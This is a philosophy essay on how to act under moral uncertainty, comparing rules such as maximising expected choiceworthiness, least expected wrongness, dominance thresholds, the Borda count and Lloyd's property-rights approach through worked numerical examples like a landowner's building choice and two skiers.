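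Suppose the landowner is sure that, if his two theories were equally probable, he would have equal reason to choose the strip and the reserve. We can then calculate k. At equal credences, the strip scores 4 + 30k and the reserve 50k, which are equal when k is 0.2. At his actual credences, the strip scores 9.6, the reserve 8 and the houses 6, so he should build on the strip.

In 2006 the philosopher Jacob Ross suggested working backwards from such judgements to find out how the theories compare. His approach doesn't explain what makes the comparisons true. Stefan Riedener's constructivism offers an explanation. According to Riedener, the comparisons result from ideal deliberation, guided by certain epistemic norms, about what an agent ought to do in light of her uncertainty. They therefore don't hold independently of uncertain agents.

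The main attraction of Riedener's view is that it doesn't need any mysterious facts about how theories compare. MacAskill, by contrast, has argued that choiceworthiness is an objective magnitude, like electric charge. One object can have more charge than another whatever unit we use. If choiceworthiness is like that, k has a true value but we have no way to measure it, whereas Riedener at least tells us where to look for k's value.

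The drawback of constructivism is that it gives the least help to those who need it most. The landowner wanted an exchange rate because he didn't know what to do, but constructivism requires him to know that before he can find the rate. Hedden makes the point about expected value in general, which at best can take us from a smaller set of judgements about what uncertain agents should do to a larger one. That is still useful, just as it is useful to derive the weight of a death from a judgement about acceptable risk. But two careful people could start from different judgements and arrive at different rates, and neither would be mistaken unless the norms of deliberation ruled out one of those judgements.

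### Whether Carr and Olsen avoid the problem

Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that we ask directly how valuable each act might be, instead of comparing theories. The agent divides her credence among hypotheses about an act's genuine value, whatever that is, rather than among theories. She then multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds up the results. A later paper, *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, writes the expected choiceworthiness of an act a as the sum of cr(u(a) = λ) × λ, where cr is the agent's credence, u(a) is the act's genuine choiceworthiness, and λ ranges over its possible values.

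Under this approach, the landowner might have a credence of 0.6 that the reserve is worth 0 and 0.4 that it is worth 100, or 0.6 that it is worth 0 and 0.4 that it is worth 10. If he treats the other acts in the same way, the first set of credences, which corresponds to k = 1, leads him to choose the reserve, and the second, which corresponds to k = 0.1, leads him to choose the strip. He no longer has to compare theories, but he has to decide which credences to have, and this seems to be the same decision.

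Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, makes this objection with a character called Extani*, who can't decide whether to eat fish. He finds a blog post in which Peter Singer recommends maximising the expected value of one function, and an old manuscript in which W. D. Ross recommends maximising the expected value of another. Extani* thinks only about the two functions, not the theories behind them. He has no reason to believe the functions share a unit, so he can't justifiably combine them.

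Aboodi thinks other people can use Carr's method. Inti is also unsure about eating fish, but her doubts come from her own conflicting intuitions. Animal suffering seems negligible to her compared with human concerns, but she suspects that this is prejudice. If the first intuition is right, eating the fish is worth 1 and avoiding it −1. She then keeps the same unit and supposes that the first intuition is wrong. Missing her lunch is as frustrating as before, so avoiding the fish is still worth −1, but eating it is now worth −6. If she thinks both possibilities are equally likely, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding −1, so she should leave the fish.

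If Inti's comparison is justified, it is because she constructed both hypotheses herself using one unit. Aboodi points out that it would be just as justified if she called them theories. So the justification depends on where the scores come from.

The landowner could also be uncertain about the exchange rate, but his choice can then depend on which theory's points he uses as the unit. Suppose he thinks k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1. Its average is 0.55, so the strip scores 18 and the reserve 22, and he chooses the reserve. If he instead measures everything in points on theory 2, a point on theory 1 is worth either 10 or 1 of these, for an average of 5.5. The houses then score 33, the strip 50.4 and the reserve 40, so he chooses the strip, even though his credences are the same. Inti avoids this problem because she has a reason to hold the frustration of missing lunch fixed. The landowner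 needs a similar reason before probabilities over exchange rates can help him.

Olsen's rule is in much the same position as Carr's. Before an agent can say how probable it is that her act is wrong to degree 100, she has to know which acts would be wrong to that degree on each theory, so her probabilities already depend on an exchange rate between the theories.

Olsen may have one advantage in that we know something about wrongness apart from any particular theory, such as its links with guilt and blame. Sepielli later proposed using such links to compare theories. If two theories recommend the same amount of blame for an act, perhaps the reasons against it are equally strong on both.

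Hedden replies that theories can disagree about blame for reasons unrelated to how wrong an act is. One theory might imply that nobody deserves blame because nobody has the right kind of free will. A consequentialist theory implies that we should blame people when blaming them does some good, which may have little to do with how wrongly they acted. These are serious problems for a general method, but they don't show that blame is never evidence. Suppose the landowner thinks that he should feel about as guilty for draining the marsh, on theory 2, as he should for destroying a neighbour's garden, on theory 1. He has then learned something about k, provided his theories don't disagree about guilt itself.

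### Nissan-Rozen's counterexample

Some philosophers think the search for exchange rates is misguided. In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) offers a counterexample to maximising expected moral value and to a larger family of rules for moral uncertainty. He argues that these rules fail because comparisons of moral value between theories are meaningless.

His argument relies on a principle he calls Standard Dominance and concerns people who are unsure how risk-averse they morally ought to be. *Moral Uncertainty* treats it as an argument that we can't plausibly account for both moral and empirical uncertainty at once. The following invented case, which is not his, shows how the two can conflict.

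Suppose the landowner can build a sluice that would help only the wildlife in a wet spring and only the villagers in a dry one, and that the two kinds of spring are equally likely. He divides his credence equally between a theory on which only villagers matter and one on which only wildlife matters, and this time we assume that the theories share a scale. The sluice is worth 100 on the theory on which the group it helps matters, and 0 on the other. Leaving the stream alone is worth 45 on both.

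If he knew the spring would be wet, the sluice would have an expected value of (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 100) = 50, so he should build it. The same is true if he knew it would be dry. So it may seem obvious that he should build it without waiting to find out.

But suppose both theories require caution. On the first, an even chance of 100 or 0 is worth only as much as a certain 40, and on the second it is worth only 30. Before he knows the weather, the sluice has an expected value of (0.5 × 40) + (0.5 × 30) = 35. Leaving the stream alone is worth 45, which is better on both theories. So he should leave it alone now, even though he would build the sluice whatever he learned about the weather.

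The conflict depends on the common scale, which fits Nissan-Rozen's diagnosis. Without a common scale, we couldn't say that the sluice is better in a wet spring, because it would be better on one theory and worse on the other.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that Standard Dominance shouldn't seem plausible to anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously and is unsure how cautious morality requires her to be. A similar reply works well for the sluice. On both theories, the reason against building it is that it is a gamble, and it stops being one once the landowner knows the weather. So it isn't surprising that he should choose differently before he knows.

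The same conflict can arise without moral uncertainty. Suppose the two theories are replaced by two villagers, Ann and Bob. The sluice would benefit one of them by 100, with the weather determining which, while leaving the stream alone would benefit each by 45. The sluice gives the higher total in either kind of spring, 100 rather than 90, but Ann and Bob are cautious and would both rather he left the stream alone. Few people would conclude that Ann's welfare can't be compared with Bob's, so a conflict of this form doesn't show that comparisons between theories are meaningless. It does show that someone who makes them has to decide whether to respect the theories' caution or to reason separately about each way the facts might turn out.

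## Handling absolute prohibitions, bare rankings and enormous stakes

An exchange rate between theories is useful only if both assign numbers to acts. Some theories forbid an act however much good it would do, and it is hard to see what number could express that. Others rank acts without measuring how much better one is than another. A theory can also assign a number so large that even a tiny credence in the theory settles the choice.

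### Infinite wrongness

An absolute prohibition in a moral theory forbids a kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, whatever the consequences of refraining. The obvious way to represent this is to score a violation as infinitely wrong, so that no amount of good can make up for it.

If breaking an absolute prohibition counts as infinitely wrong, any act with a positive probability of breaking one has infinite expected wrongness. Driving a friend to the airport carries some chance of killing a pedestrian, so it would have the same expected wrongness as running the pedestrian over deliberately. Small credences in moral theories cause the same problem. Someone with a one-in-a-million credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying could never tell a lie unless the alternative might be infinitely wrong too.

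When two prohibitions conflict, the calculation breaks down. Suppose, as an illustration, that a violent man asks a hotel clerk whether his wife is staying there. She is, and the clerk has to answer yes or no. One theory absolutely forbids lying, and another absolutely forbids betraying an innocent person to an attacker. The clerk has a credence of 0.01 in the first and 0.99 in the second:

Say no: 0.01 × ∞ = ∞

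Say yes: 0.99 × ∞ = ∞

Neither answer has lower expected wrongness, even though one is 99 times as likely to violate a prohibition. If fulfilling an absolute duty also counts as infinitely right, each answer's expected rightness is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Tarsney points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that this would plausibly happen to every option, since anything we do has some chance of fulfilling an absolute duty and some chance of violating one.

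The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to avoid infinities. One gives each act two scores, the first for violations and the second for everything else, and uses the second only to break ties in the first. Under this method, the clerk should say no, but a person should still refuse to drive to the airport if staying at home is even slightly less likely to kill someone.

The other approach caps the value of the good that competes with the prohibition. Suppose the value of saving lives approaches but never reaches 100 as the number of lives grows, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Then no number of lives saved can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but enough lives can justify any risk of killing one below 10 per cent. The drawback is that each extra life saved has to count for less than the one before.

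Someone using the least-expected-wrongness rule may need neither device. According to an absolutist theory, letting people die isn't wrong if only a forbidden killing could save them, so its wrongness score is 0. Any positive score for the killing then rules it out for an agent who is certain of the theory and the facts. The size of that score matters only when she is uncertain, and absolutist theories seldom specify it.

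### Thresholds and the two skiers

An absolutist could do without scores and forbid an act only if the probability that it violates a prohibition reaches some threshold. One worry is that any threshold looks arbitrary, since it is hard to see why an act should be permitted at a probability of 0.27 and forbidden at 0.28.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a more technical objection in 2006. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will start an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. Your theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others, but absolutely forbids killing people who pose a threat innocently. You can't tell which kind of threat either skier is. Suppose the prohibition applies when the chance of killing an innocent person is above 10 per cent, and each skier has an independent 8 per cent chance of being innocent.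 Each shooting is permitted on its own, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 per cent, so you may not shoot both.

Judging each shot separately to avoid this problem has an implausible result if you can kill both skiers with one bullet. That single act carries a 15 per cent risk, so you would be allowed to kill them with two bullets but not with one.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch apply the threshold to each potential victim instead. Neither skier faces more than an 8 per cent risk of a wrongful death, so you may shoot both, however many bullets you use. But the problem returns when several acts might each wrong the same person. Michael Huemer adds that this approach favours spreading risks over many people. With a 10 per cent threshold, you could impose a 9 per cent risk of death on each of 1,000 people, and expect to kill 90 of them, but you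 couldn't impose an 11 per cent risk on one person.

Finite wrongness scores do better, though not perfectly. Suppose killing an innocent skier is wrong to degree 50 and sparing a deliberate attacker is wrong to degree 10. If a skier has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent, shooting him has an expected wrongness of 0.08 × 50 = 4 and sparing him 0.92 × 10 = 9.2, so you should shoot. If there are two such skiers and one bullet must hit both or neither, shooting has an expected wrongness of 8. Sparing them is wrong only if both are attackers, so its expected wrongness is 0.92² × 20 = 16.9, and you should still shoot. But if each skier had a 15 per cent chance of being innocent, you should shoot either one alone (7.5 against 8.5) but not both with one bullet (15 against 14.45). The separate and joint verdicts now conflict only in a narrow range of close cases.

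### Tarsney's threshold of one half

Tarsney defends thresholds on behalf of deontologists, using stochastic dominance instead of expectations. One act stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. Each has a 50 per cent chance of paying at least $1, but only the first could pay $2. We can tell that the first ticket dominates without knowing how much better $2 is than $1.

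Tarsney imagines having tickets to a big game when he may have promised his friend Petunia to help paint her house. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise is worth +∞ and breaking one −∞. If it is exactly 50 per cent likely that he promised, the chances of doing at least as well as each level are:

| | −∞ | +5 | +20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
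| Game | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting dominates the game, so he ought to paint. If the probability of a promise were 0.49, the game would have a 0.51 chance of reaching 20 and painting only a 0.49 chance, so painting would no longer dominate, which is why the threshold is one half. The infinities cause no problem because only the order of the outcomes matters, so scores of +9,001 and −9,001 would give the same result. The argument also works if he remembers promising but was on strong painkillers at the time and doubts that such a promise binds him.

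The threshold of one half depends on his knowing what each option is worth apart from the promise. If his team has a one-in-three chance of losing, which would make the game worth −10, the threshold falls to 0.4.

It also depends on treating a kept promise as better than an innocent afternoon at the game. Suppose keeping a promise only avoids a wrong, so that painting is worth 5 whether or not he promised. Then only the game could be worth 20, so painting doesn't dominate unless he is certain that he promised. If we instead compare the acts only by their wrongness, painting dominates however unlikely the promise is, because painting is certainly not wrong and going to the game might be. An absolutist who sees duties only as things one must not violate therefore has little reason to accept a threshold of one half. Tarsney reports that, given enough background uncertainty about how choiceworthy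 the options are, dominance no longer requires both the bonus for keeping a promise and the penalty for breaking it, but the threshold can then be arbitrarily close to zero.

A threshold of one half is alarmingly lax for serious wrongs, because it would let a judge punish someone who had a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney replies that dominance is only a minimum requirement, and that deontologists can add stricter principles. He concedes that if those principles depend on both the probability and the seriousness of a wrong, they start to resemble expected value.

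Tarsney responds to the skiers case by arguing that you face two choices whenever you could shoot each skier separately, even if you carry out both with one bullet. You may therefore shoot both. If you can only hit both or neither, you face one choice, and its risk is too high. He admits that this is very counterintuitive, but thinks absolutists have to accept something like it.

To show why, Tarsney asks us to suppose that someone may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten. Then presumably a thousand people may each do so, and one person may do so a thousand times. She may also take all thousand risks at once by pressing a single button. Now suppose that the button is her only option, that the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and that she knows their names. She would be knowingly killing ten people to save 10,000, which absolutism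 forbids. An absolutist has to reject one of these steps, and he thinks the least bad one to reject is the step from a thousand separate choices to a single choice.

### Whether deontologists should multiply at all

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that deontologists shouldn't multiply values by probabilities. He agrees that risk matters. You may not take a short cut across farmland where children might be playing, especially in the school holidays, when more of them are about. At harvest time, when a strict rule keeps the children away, you may cross it to deliver food to people in a famine. But these cases show only that a higher risk of harm never helps to justify an act, not that we should multiply the risk by anything.

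Tenenbaum questions what multiplying an act's wrongness by its probability would measure. Someone who aims to produce as much welfare as possible can treat an expectation as an estimate of how much she will produce. A deontologist who thinks lying is wrong because it is disrespectful has no such total to estimate, and it is unclear whether a remark with a one-in-ten chance of being a lie is a tenth as disrespectful as a lie.

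On Tenenbaum's view, moral rules apply to intentional acts, and what you know determines which of these you can perform. Suppose you promised your wife something but can't remember what. Your best guess is that you promised to buy yogurt, but that isn't very likely. Tenenbaum thinks you should try to find out what you promised. If you can't, you can no longer intentionally keep the promise, so that duty lapses, though you may still have others, such as a duty to make up for it. Buying yogurt is the act most likely to fulfill the promise, but that doesn't mean you ought to do it. Similarly, he treats endangering someone as a different kind of act from killing them, rather than as a fraction of a killing.

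This explains why a host should find out whether her guest is vegetarian, and why she can stop asking once she knows. But an agent who can't find out has to decide which kind of act she would be performing, and the boundaries between the kinds are vague.

The view is also less plausible when many lives are at stake. Tenenbaum describes a man in a boat who can try to rescue three people in one bay, with a 0.98 chance of success, or three in another, with a 0.97 chance. Tenenbaum thinks it is permissible for the man to toss a coin, even with twenty people in each bay. With 10,000 in each, tossing a coin would save 50 fewer people in expectation than going to the first bay, and it is much harder to believe that this is permissible.

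Lazar thinks deontologists can keep two claims from standard decision theory, that we can compare the strengths of reasons and that we should multiply each reason's strength by its probability. He argues that changing the strengths can produce any verdict that a different way of discounting for probability could. For example, he thinks a soldier who kills an innocent person does something worse the likelier it was that the victim was innocent. That is a point about respect, so it belongs in the strength of the reason against the killing.

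He rejects the demand to choose the act with the highest total because of cases like these. You may divert a runaway trolley from ten people towards two. You may save your son from one trolley instead of saving ten strangers from another. But you may not divert a trolley from your son towards two strangers. If every reason had a single strength, saving your son would outweigh saving ten strangers, which would outweigh not killing two, so you would also be allowed to divert the last trolley.

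Lazar therefore measures two kinds of strength. A reason's requiring strength is its power to make failing to act on it wrong, and its justifying strength is its power to make an act permissible. Saving ten strangers can justify killing two, but it can't require you to let your son die. On one of his rules, an act is permissible if all the reasons for it outweigh the requiring reasons against it, with each reason weighted by its probability.

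He objects that earlier expected-value accounts, including Olsen's, leave out this distinction, and with it supererogation and the option of doing less than the best. He adds that they contain no argument for taking expectations. As the burning house example showed, Olsen's rule does leave out supererogation when a rescue is risky.

Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, extend the distinction between requiring and justifying strength to doubts about theories. In one case, you can stop a trolley from killing five strangers only by sacrificing your legs. You divide your credence equally between a commonsense theory, on which this is optional, and a demanding one, on which you must do it. On both theories, rescuing has a requiring strength of 5 and a justifying strength of 5. Refusing has a requiring strength of 0.5 on both, but its justifying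 strength is 10 on the commonsense theory and 0.5 on the demanding one. Its expected justifying strength is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 5.25. This is more than the requiring strength of rescuing, so you may refuse. With eight strangers, rescuing would have a requiring strength of 8, and you would have to rescue them. The least-expected-wrongness rule requires the rescue even for five, because rescuing is certainly permissible and refusing might be wrong.

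### Theories that only rank

If a theory ranks acts without measuring the gaps between them, we can't take an expectation of its scores, but we can borrow a voting method. William MacAskill proposed using the Borda count, which treats theories as voters, as Lloyd explains in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. In a simple version, an act gets one point from a theory for each act the theory ranks below it. We then multiply each theory's points by the agent's credence in that theory and add up the results.

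Suppose the landowner's two theories only rank his options. Theory 1 (0.6) puts houses first, then the strip, then the reserve, and theory 2 (0.4) reverses the order:

Houses: (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 0) = 1.2

Strip: (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 1) = 1.0

Reserve: (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 2) = 0.8

Under the Borda count, he should build the houses, but when the theories had scores, both range and variance scaling favoured the strip. The Borda count treats every step down a ranking as equal, so it can't favour a good compromise unless the compromise also ranks high. This limitation is reasonable if the theories contain only rankings, but using the method on theories that supply more would needlessly discard information.

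The count also depends on how many options there are. Suppose someone suggests two uglier versions of the reserve, one with a fence and one with a taller fence. Both theories rank the fenced version just below the original, and the version with the taller fence just below that. The houses now score 2.4, the strip 2.2 and the original reserve 2.8, so the reserve wins because of two added options that both theories rank below it.

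The Borda count also doesn't protect an agent from the value pump, in which she pays for a series of swaps and ends up where she started. Each swap involves only two acts, so the Borda count ranks whichever is probably better first.

### Small credences in enormous wrongs

Suppose, in another invented case, that a woman has promised to wash a sick neighbour's sheets. She is 99.9 per cent confident that breaking the promise would be wrong to degree 10 and that washing the sheets would not be wrong at all. But she has a credence of 0.001 in a theory on which killing a dust mite is wrong to degree 1 and promises don't matter, and there are a million mites in the sheets:

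Wash: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

Break the promise: 0.999 × 10 = 9.99

So she should leave the sheets dirty, although she is almost certain that doing so is wrong. Philosophers call a rule fanatical if a tiny probability of something important enough can always outweigh near-certainty.

A large but unlikely good can dominate an expected-value calculation, just as a large but unlikely wrong can. Kaczmarek and Lloyd describe a choice between two acts. The first is worth 10 for certain. The second is worth −100 on a theory with a credence of 0.999 and 1,000,000 on a theory with a credence of 0.001, so its expected value is 900.1, far higher than the first act's. Their own rule has a similar problem with permissions. If you have a credence of 0.001 that an otherwise bad act has a justification of strength 100,000, its expected justifying strength is 100, which may be enough to permit it.

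One remedy is to cap how wrong an act can be. With a cap of 5,000, washing the sheets has an expected wrongness of 5, so the woman can keep her promise. But the cap makes all wrongs beyond 5,000 equal, so killing a billion mites would be no worse than killing a million, even if the mite theory were true. The cap also encourages taking catastrophic risks. Suppose she must choose between an act that is certainly wrong to degree 4,000 and one with a 75 per cent chance of being wrong to degree 1,000,000. Under the cap, she should choose the second, because its expected wrongness is only 3,750.

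She could instead ignore credences below, say, 0.01, but she would have to decide what counts as one possibility. Lazar considers a firefighter who may ignore any state of the world with a probability below 0.01. The firefighter could divide "the weather will turn" into many precise changes of wind and temperature until each was improbable enough to ignore. Moral theories can be divided in the same way. A credence of 0.03 in the view that insects matter falls below 0.01 if we split it equally among four versions of the view.

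Critics also object that small risks add up. Someone who ignores an independent 0.5 per cent risk of disaster 1,000 times has a 99 per cent chance of causing at least one. The objection is strong when the risks come from separate events, but weaker when they concern the truth of a single theory. The mite theory is either true on every washing day or false on every one, so the woman's probability of ever violating it stays at 0.001 however often she washes. She would still have to worry about ignoring many different improbable theories, since one of them might well be true.

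Range or variance scaling would let her wash the sheets, but only by ignoring the stakes, as it did with the crab dinner.

Some philosophers accept fanaticism because the alternatives seem worse. Kaczmarek and Lloyd report an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that anyone who rejects it must either pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Kaczmarek and Lloyd also suggest that strange credences may be the problem. In the woman's case, a credence below about one in 100,000 would reverse the verdict. She should also ask why killing a mite counts for a tenth as much as breaking a promise, since the million depends on that ratio. Checking these numbers is better than changing the rule for every choice to fix one, but it won't help if she still believes them afterwards.

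### Dividing influence between theories

Another approach, the moral parliament, gives each theory a share of influence instead of adding up scores. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. Without bargaining, a theory with 51 per cent of the seats would win every simple-majority vote, as under the favourite-theory rule. Bargaining lets minority delegates concede questions that matter little to their theory in return for support on questions that matter more.

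Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a bargaining theory in 2019, though they tentatively prefer maximising expected choiceworthiness. In their theory, parties representing different moral theories negotiate over what the agent should do. They use a version of the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal, with each gain raised to the power of the agent's credence in that party's theory. This requires an assumption about what would happen without a deal, such as a lottery picking one theory to decide or the agent doing nothing. Because the negotiation is imaginary, no fact settles which to assume.

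Lloyd contrasts these approaches using a banker who plans to give most of her earnings to charity. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations. On each theory, a dollar given to its preferred cause does five times as much good as a dollar given to the other. If the two theories share a scale, then:

A dollar for health: (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4

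A dollar for future generations: (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 5) = 2.6

To maximise expected choiceworthiness, a donor with $100 should give it all to health, which has an expected value of 340. Lloyd thinks it more appropriate to give $60 to health and $40 to future generations, although the expected value is only 308.

Nash bargaining can produce the 60/40 split, but not if one theory is more cautious than the other. Suppose that without a deal, a lottery would give the health theory a 60 per cent chance of all the money, and that this theory values any share of the money at its square root. A certain 36 per cent is then as good, on that theory, as the lottery, because √0.36 = 0.6. This weakens the theory's bargaining position, so it gets only about half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less because it is more cautious. He also objects that the method doesn't apply to theories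 that violate the axioms of expected utility, such as Tenenbaum's deontology.

In Lloyd's own property-rights theory, an imaginary agent represents each moral theory and owns a share of the banker's money proportional to her credence in that theory. The agents can spend their shares or trade with each other. With only two charities to choose from, they have nothing to trade, so she divides the money 60/40. If she were also choosing a career, the agent for future generations might want more of her time for climate research, and the agent for health might want more money for its charities. Both could then benefit by trading working hours for donations. When an option can't be divided, a lottery determines which agent decides what to do, and each agent starts with a chance of winning proportional to her credence in its theory.

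This prevents small credences from dominating. The mite theory would give the sheets a one-in-a-thousand chance of staying dirty, instead of guaranteeing it. But the shares don't depend on the stakes. If everything mattered a thousand times more on the future-generations theory, the banker would still divide her money 60/40, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness would have her give all of it to future generations. And since the cook can't compromise between crab and stew, the lottery would apparently give her a 51 per cent chance of boiling the crabs, however terrible that might be.

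Lloyd also treats moral doubt differently from doubt about facts. Suppose the banker were sure that only health mattered, and were 60 per cent confident that one clinic cured five times as many people per dollar as another and 40 per cent confident of the reverse. She should give everything to the first clinic, because splitting the money would cure fewer people in expectation. Lloyd agrees that proportional splitting looks like a bias when the doubt is about facts, but he finds that his intuition in favour of it survives reflection when the doubt is moral. Anyone who doesn't share that intuition will need another reason for the banker to accept 308 when she could have 340.

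## Judging whether the rule guides choice

The banker could quickly work out her donations because Lloyd had specified her credences and the value of each dollar. People with real moral doubts have to find such numbers themselves, which raises the question of whether any of these rules can help them choose.

### Criteria and procedures

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Eugene Bales distinguished between a criterion, which states what makes acts right, and a procedure, which an agent can follow to reach a decision. For example, the criterion for a baked loaf might be that its centre has reached about 95 degrees, while the procedure for a baker without a thermometer is to tap the bottom and listen. Critics had complained that utilitarianism is useless because people can't tell which act will produce the most welfare. Bales replied that utilitarianism is a criterion, so it doesn't matter that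 it makes a poor procedure. Olsen points out that Ross had said something similar in 1939. When a critic objected that Ross's theory was harder to apply than Moore's, Ross answered that being easy to apply is no evidence that a theory is true.

Smith expects more of a theory of subjective rightness. She requires its principles, taken together, to offer guidance whenever an agent has to decide. The agent must be able to use them with the time, information and ability she has at that moment.

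A principle can meet Smith's requirement even if the agent fails to do what it prescribes. In one example, John wants to stop at red traffic lights and go at green ones. He sees a red light and decides to stop, but the light is a beer advertisement and the traffic light is green. His principle guided his decision, even though stopping violated it. Smith cares about this kind of guidance because people who can't use their moral values to make a choice can't express those values in their decisions, which undermines their autonomy. She discusses only doubts about non-moral facts, so applying her requirement to doubts about moral theories extends it.

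The guidance also has to describe acts in terms the agent can use. "Send them down the stairs" helps Pete, the security guard, but "do whatever saves the most people" doesn't.

### Olsen's concession

Olsen concedes that the least-expected-wrongness rule fails Smith's requirement. To use it, an agent would have to know what her alternatives are, how wrong each might be, and exactly how justified she is in believing that it is wrong to each of those degrees. Even if she knew all this, she would rarely have time to do the arithmetic.

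Olsen adds that Smith's and Feldman's accounts fail too. An agent may not know which of Smith's ranked principles is the highest she can use. Feldman's procedure requires her to know what she thinks about the morality of risk, and she may not know that either. Olsen suspects that no plausible theory of subjective rightness would pass.

His main defence is that he offered the rule to identify what subjectively right acts have in common, not as a procedure for choosing. Such acts include Jill's giving the safe drug and a mother's giving her feverish child a Tylenol that she doesn't know is deadly. He thinks the rule does identify what they share. He agrees that a usable procedure would be worth having, but he would look for it separately.

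This is consistent, but it gives up a good deal, because one reason for adding subjective rightness was to help people like Pete. We already had a criterion that people often can't apply, objective rightness. A criterion can still give some guidance without a full calculation, as it does for Jill, who doesn't need an exact score for killing John.

### What a fast computer would change

Some obstacles are only a matter of labour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the worry that maximising expected utility is infeasible in ethics because even ordinary choices have complex effects. Suppose a council is comparing 12 routes for a road, using 20 traffic forecasts, 5 sets of weights for the duties involved, and 6 moral theories. That makes 600 possible cases and 7,200 multiplications. At ten seconds each, they would take someone 20 hours by hand, but a laptop could do them in well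 under a second. A computer might also improve the forecasts and suggest routes the council had missed.

But the council would still have to supply 7,200 scores. If the councillors don't know how wrong it is to demolish a family's home compared with breaking a promise to cyclists, the computer has nothing to multiply. It can catch inconsistencies, such as when a councillor rates one wrong ten times as serious as a second, the second twice as serious as a third, and the first only five times as serious as the third, but it can't show her which rating to change. It can also rescale the theories' scores by any method she chooses, but she has to decide whether that method makes them comparable.

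It is also difficult to assign probabilities to moral theories. The council can check its traffic forecasts against past traffic, but it has no record of how often utilitarianism has turned out to be true. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* lists three serious worries about treating moral doubt like factual doubt: assigning intermediate probabilities to moral claims, comparing values across theories, and being unsure what to do about one's own uncertainty. A councillor can report her credences, but Olsen's rule uses the credences her evidence justifies, which faster arithmetic can't determine.

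### Whether moral uncertainty should count

Better numbers would help only if moral doubt affects what we ought to do, and MacAskill and Ord argue in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that it does. In their example, Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto, which she would enjoy equally. She is fairly confident that animal welfare has no moral value, which would make the dishes morally equal, but she finds it plausible that it does. The risotto is better on one view and no worse on the other, so ordering the foie gras seems a mistake, even if animal welfare really has no value. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require exact credences or a common scale, but for the same reason it doesn't support taking expectations in particular.

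MacAskill and Ord give the example of Sophie, who is certain that she ought not to eat any animal that is a person but doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. If only factual doubt counted, her decision might depend on which kind of doubt she had, and it could be worth spending a lot to find out. MacAskill and Ord find this bizarre. They conclude that we should treat the two kinds of doubt alike and, since expected utility is the standard approach to factual doubt, maximise expected choiceworthiness when theories are comparable. The case for treating the two kinds alike seems stronger than the case for maximising expected choiceworthiness, because people who are unsure whether deontologists should take expectations about facts have no reason to start taking them about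 theories.

### The case against counting it

Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, argues that moral uncertainty doesn't affect what we ought to do. Harman describes someone who is 90 per cent sure that an act is required and that omitting it would be only slightly wrong, but who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the act is deeply wrong. If the act is in fact required, Harman says, she should do it despite her uncertainty, even though refraining seems safer. Otherwise, Harman argues, holding a false moral view would excuse people who act on it.

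Harman gives the example of a father who comes to suspect that driving is incompatible with the proper role of women, and so refuses to teach his teenage daughter to drive. If rightness depends on the father's moral credences, we may have to say that he acts rightly in an important sense.

Weatherson's objection uses a case about self-interest. Bob can visit an art gallery on his way home. The art is beautiful, but he won't enjoy it, and he thinks it unlikely, though possible, that seeing beauty would be good for him anyway. In fact it wouldn't be. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home, even though a visit supposedly has no downside. MacAskill and Ord reply that a visit always has a downside because it takes time. They think that if Bob had two equally long routes home and one passed great architecture, he should take that one.

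Their case of Charlie is more persuasive. He is confident, but not certain, that only pleasure makes a life go well. Someone offers him a place in a machine that would make his experiences slightly more pleasant but leave him without real friendships or achievements. Accepting seems too risky, even if he is right about pleasure.

Hedden identifies three reasons for wanting a notion of subjective rightness: people often can't know the relevant facts, they need guidance anyway, and their ignorance can excuse them. He tentatively argues that none of these reasons clearly applies to moral uncertainty.

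If fundamental moral truths can be known by reasoning alone, anyone can in principle know them. Someone who doesn't know them may have good reason to think harder, but wanting a rule for hedging shows the wrong kind of motive, which Hedden and others call moral fetishism. Good people care about honesty and their friends rather than about minimising wrongness as such. Whether moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing is controversial. Even if it does, excusing an act doesn't imply that the person ought, in any sense, to have done it. For example, a brutal childhood may partly excuse a man's violence, but that doesn't mean he ought to have been violent.

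Uncertainty still seems to matter to what someone should choose, even when reasoning alone could resolve it. Imagine a nurse who has to give an injection immediately. The correct dose follows by arithmetic from figures on the patient's chart, but she has no time to work it out. A small dose would help somewhat, and a large one would either cure the patient or kill him. Surely she should give the small dose, even though she could have worked out the correct one with more time.

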